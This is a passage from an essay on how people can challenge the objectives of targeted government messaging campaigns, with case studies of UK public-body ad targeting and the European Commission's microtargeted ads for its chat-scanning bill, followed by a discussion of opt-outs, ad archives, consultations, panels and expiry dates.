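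The procedures for the first three objections have gaps. European data protection law gives people an absolute right to refuse direct marketing, but the city could argue that a text about a debt isn't marketing. Regulators sometimes act against a government's methods. In 2019, the UK's Advertising Standards Authority ruled that the Department for Work and Pensions had run misleading advertisements about Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The EU's ban on manipulative AI in Article 5(1)(a) also covers methods, but only harmful ones.

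No comparable body has the job of hearing her objection to the target. A court could decide whether the city had the legal power to send the texts and followed the required procedure, but judges usually let the city decide matters such as whether to seek full payment or offer payment plans. Even if she won on the other three points, the target would stay the same. The system would stop texting her, using benefit records and making false claims about bailiffs, but it would still try to get everyone else to pay in full within 14 days.

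### Messages that only their recipients see

People can object to a target only if they can tell what it is, and a single text reveals little about it. The UK Home Office sent out vans with signs telling people in the country illegally to go home, and later put warnings about knife crime on boxes of fried chicken. Both campaigns caused an outcry because anyone could see them. In the University of Edinburgh's *Police and government use online ‘influence’ tactics to tackle crime*, the researcher Ben Collier says that it is potentially much harder to hold officials to account when such messages appear in living rooms and on phones. The chicken-box campaign supports his view, because it also included targeted online advertisements but the public reaction focused on the boxes.

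For *Influence government* (2022), Collier, Flynn and colleagues searched government websites for terms such as "behaviour change" to learn how UK public bodies use targeted advertising. They collected 154 public documents: 38 on local government, 56 on central government strategy and training, 30 from suppliers and 30 on particular campaigns. Agencies and contractors have reasons to publicize and exaggerate their successes, so the documents are better evidence of what public bodies have tried than of how often or how well it worked.

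Some of the examples are surprisingly intimate. According to a government training podcast, the Home Office used purchasing data to find people who had recently bought candles, then played them fire safety advertisements through their smart speakers. When young people searched Google for services that knock websites offline, the National Crime Agency showed them advertisements warning that buying such attacks is illegal. During the six-month campaign, purchases of these attacks stopped growing in the UK but rose sharply in comparable countries.

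That campaign also illustrates why Collier and colleagues don't reject targeted advertising outright. Scammers, sellers of illegal services and extremist groups use the same tools, and a government that refuses to use them leaves those groups unopposed. The researchers think the state has some duty to respond to these groups, or to help communities do so. A teenager searching for an illegal service can also probably tell why the warning appeared, so the warning is easier to defend than an advertisement prompted by someone's candle purchase.

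A larger study, *Influence government, platform power and the patchwork profile*, shows how public bodies choose their audiences. Collier, Stewart and colleagues searched Meta's Ad Library, an archive of Facebook and Instagram advertisements, once a month from January to June 2023. They found 15,325 advertisements from 363 UK public advertisers, including councils, police forces and health bodies. Some were aimed at fewer than a hundred people and others at more than a million.

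Meta doesn't let advertisers select people by religion or ethnicity. Public bodies often have good reasons to reach a particular religious or ethnic group, so they approximate it by combining many small categories of interest, behavior and location into what researchers call "patchwork profiles". Tower Hamlets, a London council, wanted people to attend a meeting with the police about hate crime. It chose dozens of interests, such as Quran reading and hijab fashion, and added people who were especially active online during Ramadan. It then excluded anyone interested in drinking, online gambling or various right-wing American commentators.

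Luton Council used a much shorter list of Islamic interests to target COVID-19 vaccination advertisements featuring cricketers talking about getting the vaccine. A recruitment advertisement for the intelligence services targeted universities and small postcode areas, some with large Black populations. The Home Office ran a campaign to deter refugees in France and Belgium from crossing the Channel, and divided it into more than 600 segments. One of its advertisements, aimed at Arabic speakers who had recently been in Brussels, reached people as far away as Oman and Bangladesh.

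A Muslim resident of Tower Hamlets might welcome the invitation but object to how the council found her, though she couldn't learn that from the advertisement. A Muslim neighbor who enjoys online gambling might never learn about the meeting. The council may not know exactly who saw the advertisement, because Meta's software can adjust the audience based on how people respond, and Meta doesn't explain to advertisers how the software determines that two people are similar.

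The researchers had special access to Meta's data, but even they could see only the categories and the advertisements. They couldn't tell whether a policymaker, a communications officer or a contractor had chosen the categories. Without knowing who chose a target, someone who wants to object to it can't tell who has the power to change it.

### The European Commission's advertisements for its own bill

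A case from 2023 raised several of these objections at once. In May 2022, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed a law against online child sexual abuse material. The law would have let national authorities require digital services to scan users' communications, including encrypted messages. Supporters saw it as essential for protecting children, while critics called it "chat control" and warned of mass surveillance. The Netherlands was among the member states most opposed to it.

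In September 2023, the Commission's home affairs department hired a contractor to promote the proposal on X to adults in the Netherlands. noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, reports that the campaign excluded users interested in certain keywords. These included "brexit", "Christian", the politicians Marine Le Pen and Giorgia Meloni, the German party Alternative für Deutschland, and #Qatargate, a corruption scandal in the European Parliament. noyb concluded that the Commission wanted to reach liberal and left-wing users and avoid conservative ones. People chose these exclusions, and the case did not depend on a system that learns.

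One advertisement told readers that 95% of Dutch people considered detecting child abuse online at least as important as their online privacy. noyb cited media reports that the figure was misleading because it came from the Commission's own polls, which hadn't mentioned the drawbacks of scanning. Jones (2023), in *EU Commission faces complaint over microtargeted adverts on child sexual abuse bill*, adds that X's rules prohibited targeting by political affiliation or religion. The Commission itself had pressed X to tighten those rules.

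noyb complained on November 16, 2023, on behalf of a Dutch user who had seen the advertisement. The complaint went to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data. The Commission said it was reviewing the campaign and that it regularly updated its guidance for social media staff and contractors.

heise online's *Advertising for chat control* describes the Commission's defense. The department said that it had a limited budget and that focusing on a specific group would get the most effect for the money. It also argued that the public interest justified any use of personal data, since the Treaty on European Union authorizes the Commission to inform the public.

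The supervisor rejected these arguments on December 13, 2024. EU data law gives special protection to data about political opinions, and the Commission had not obtained the complainant's explicit consent to use such data about him. A general power to inform people was not a legal basis for selecting them by their politics. The Commission was still responsible even though it had hired a contractor and used X's tools, because the supervisor found that the Commission controlled the processing.

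The supervisor reprimanded the Commission but, according to noyb, considered a fine unnecessary because the Commission had stopped the practice. Brussels Signal's *EC illegally targeted adverts at citizens using sensitive personal data, watchdog finds* (2024) quotes the view that the supervisor could have gone further and imposed a ban. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission took note of the decision and would assess it. noyb's case log, *C073-01 European Commission*, lists the case as "partly won". The campaign had ended before the procedure began, and the procedure took almost 13 months.

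### What the ruling left open

The ruling doesn't settle whether the Commission should have been trying to win Dutch support for its bill with this advertisement. The supervisor's reasoning about political data would not have applied if the Commission had shown the same advertisement, with the same poll figure, to every adult in the Netherlands. An advertisement telling people how to report child abuse would have broken the same rules if it had used the same exclusions without consent.

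The Commission has a reasonable case for promoting the bill, since it proposes EU laws and has to explain them, and opponents were campaigning too. But the European Parliament and the member states were still deciding, and the Commission was using public money to change opinion in a country that opposed the bill. Arguing for the bill openly, where people of any politics could see and answer the argument, would be much easier to defend than keeping the argument from people because of their presumed politics.

 

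Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, came closer to raising this question. In October 2023 he complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies, that promoting the bill on social media had breached EU law and principles. In her reply, *Complaint 2091/2023/AML* (European Ombudsman, 2023), she opened an inquiry into another part of his complaint, about two former staff of the EU police agency Europol who had moved to an organization with an interest in the bill. She found insufficient grounds "for the moment" for an inquiry into the advertising, because the Commission had said it was investigating internally.

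Complaints about secrecy got further. The European Ombudsman later found maladministration in the Commission's refusal to release documents about its meetings with Thorn, which sells tools for detecting abuse material. She could apply a clear standard, the public's right of access to documents, but no similar standard governs when an executive may advertise for its own bill.

### What opt-outs and archives can change

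An opt-out lets people who object to being contacted stop the messages, at almost no cost. Opt-out rates can also help an agency notice a problem, if somebody checks them. Suppose that each time a city sends text A, 10% of recipients pay and 1% opt out, while with text B, 12% pay and 8% opt out. B brings in more payments in the first round. But if the city keeps texting everyone who has neither paid nor opted out, and these rates hold, A's total overtakes B's in the sixth round, when about 46% of the original list has paid with A and 44% with B.

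A system that optimizes only for the current round would keep choosing B. Designers could penalize each opt-out, but the system might then favor texts with an opt-out line that is easy to overlook. The city should therefore decide the wording and position of that line and not let the system change them.

Public archives help with all the other objections, because they let people see messages they didn't receive. Meta's archive also showed that the Commission's home affairs department had run similar advertisements in Czech, Italian and Portuguese in 2022. Meta took them down because they lacked the required "paid for by" notice.

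The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish advertisement archives, as EU Law Analysis (2025) explains, but this doesn't guarantee that the archives are usable. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because of problems with its archive. X has since agreed to add search filters for an advertisement's content and targeting criteria, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*. Someone could use such filters to look for government advertisements that exclude people by political keyword.

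These archives cover advertisements on platforms, not an agency's own texts, letters or chatbot conversations. An agency could publish those itself, with the share of people who got each version. It would need to take care with very small groups, because a detailed description of fewer than a hundred people might identify or stigmatize them. An archive also doesn't show the reward. The woman with the parking fine could read every text the city sent and still not know that the reward gave no credit for payment plans.

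### Challenging the objective before and during a campaign

Notice and comment would give her a chance to object before the campaign starts. US federal agencies use this procedure for most regulations. They publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the significant ones. An advertising campaign isn't normally a regulation, so agencies don't have to follow the procedure when they set its target. A city could publish its proposed reward, perhaps as part of a Reward Report, and explain in writing why it had rejected payment plans.

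The procedure takes weeks or months, and organized groups are more likely to comment than someone who is behind on her bills. The city could also answer every comment and change nothing. But she would at least have the city's reasons, which she could show to a journalist or a council member.

A citizen panel can reach people who would never send in a comment. Ireland convened 99 randomly chosen citizens to consider constitutional questions, including abortion. They recommended changing the law, and voters approved a change in 2018. Few campaign targets justify that much time and money. A city could instead keep a smaller standing panel and ask it about several campaigns a year. The city would have to publish a reply to each recommendation, so that it couldn't simply ignore the panel.

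A panel can also include people who have no vote. The case for democratic choice is weaker when a campaign targets people outside the electorate, such as the refugees in France who saw the Home Office's advertisements but couldn't vote in British elections. But a government trying to keep refugees out is unlikely to invite them onto a panel, so they would probably depend on charities or courts to object for them.

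Legislators have more power than a panel. In November 2023, a committee of the European Parliament voted to protect encrypted communications and make scanning a last resort. These changes would have altered the bill, but the vote didn't decide whether the Commission could advertise the original version. Legislators also couldn't review thousands of advertisements individually, but they could examine the few campaigns that cost the most, use sensitive data or promote a bill still under debate, and leave the rest to the other procedures.

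An expiry date forces someone to decide again, which is useful because public bodies tend to keep doing what they already do, as the trials in US cities showed. One example is the disputed temporary EU law that allowed online services to voluntarily scan messages for child abuse material. Pliauškaitė reports in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* that the law expired in April 2026, and that EU institutions reinstated it in July, until April 2028, while they kept negotiating a permanent one. End-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

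Lawmakers had to revisit the contested power because it had an expiry date, but services went about three months without a permission that lawmakers evidently wanted them to have. A campaign could avoid such a gap by falling back on a plain message the agency has already approved. If nobody renewed the city's target, for example, the system would stop adapting its messages and send everyone the same text, listing the amount owed and the ways to pay.

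### When delay costs lives

A health official could object that an epidemic leaves no time for any of this. Suppose a vaccination campaign produces 50,000 extra vaccinations a week, and every 5,000 vaccinations prevent one death. A six-week consultation before it starts would cost about 60 lives:

(50,000 / 5,000) × 6 = 60

The objection is strong against consultations and panels that must finish before a campaign begins, but weak against opt-outs and archives, which can start on the same day as the messages. It also depends on the target being right. If the campaign rewarded bookings when the real problem was a shortage of vaccine, six weeks of faster messaging would save far fewer people.

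The agency could instead start at once with an emergency target that expires after 30 days, and consult while the campaign runs. People would get the vaccine without waiting, and a mistaken target would end unless a new decision extended it. Messages already sent couldn't be undone, so the agency would still need firm limits on data and methods from the first day.

Quick expiry works only if renewal is a real decision. The UK passed its Coronavirus Act within a week in March 2020. Most of the Act's temporary powers were due to end after two years, and the House of Commons was to vote every six months on whether to keep them. Members of Parliament renewed the powers each time, but they couldn't use those votes to keep some and drop others. A health agency seeking to renew its target should have to show what the campaign achieved, publish the objections it received and let the reviewing body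 accept, reject or change the reward.

In a long epidemic, the agency may need many renewals. It can justify the first with urgency and a few weeks of data. By the third, it has had 90 days, enough time to hold the six-week consultation without pausing the campaign.
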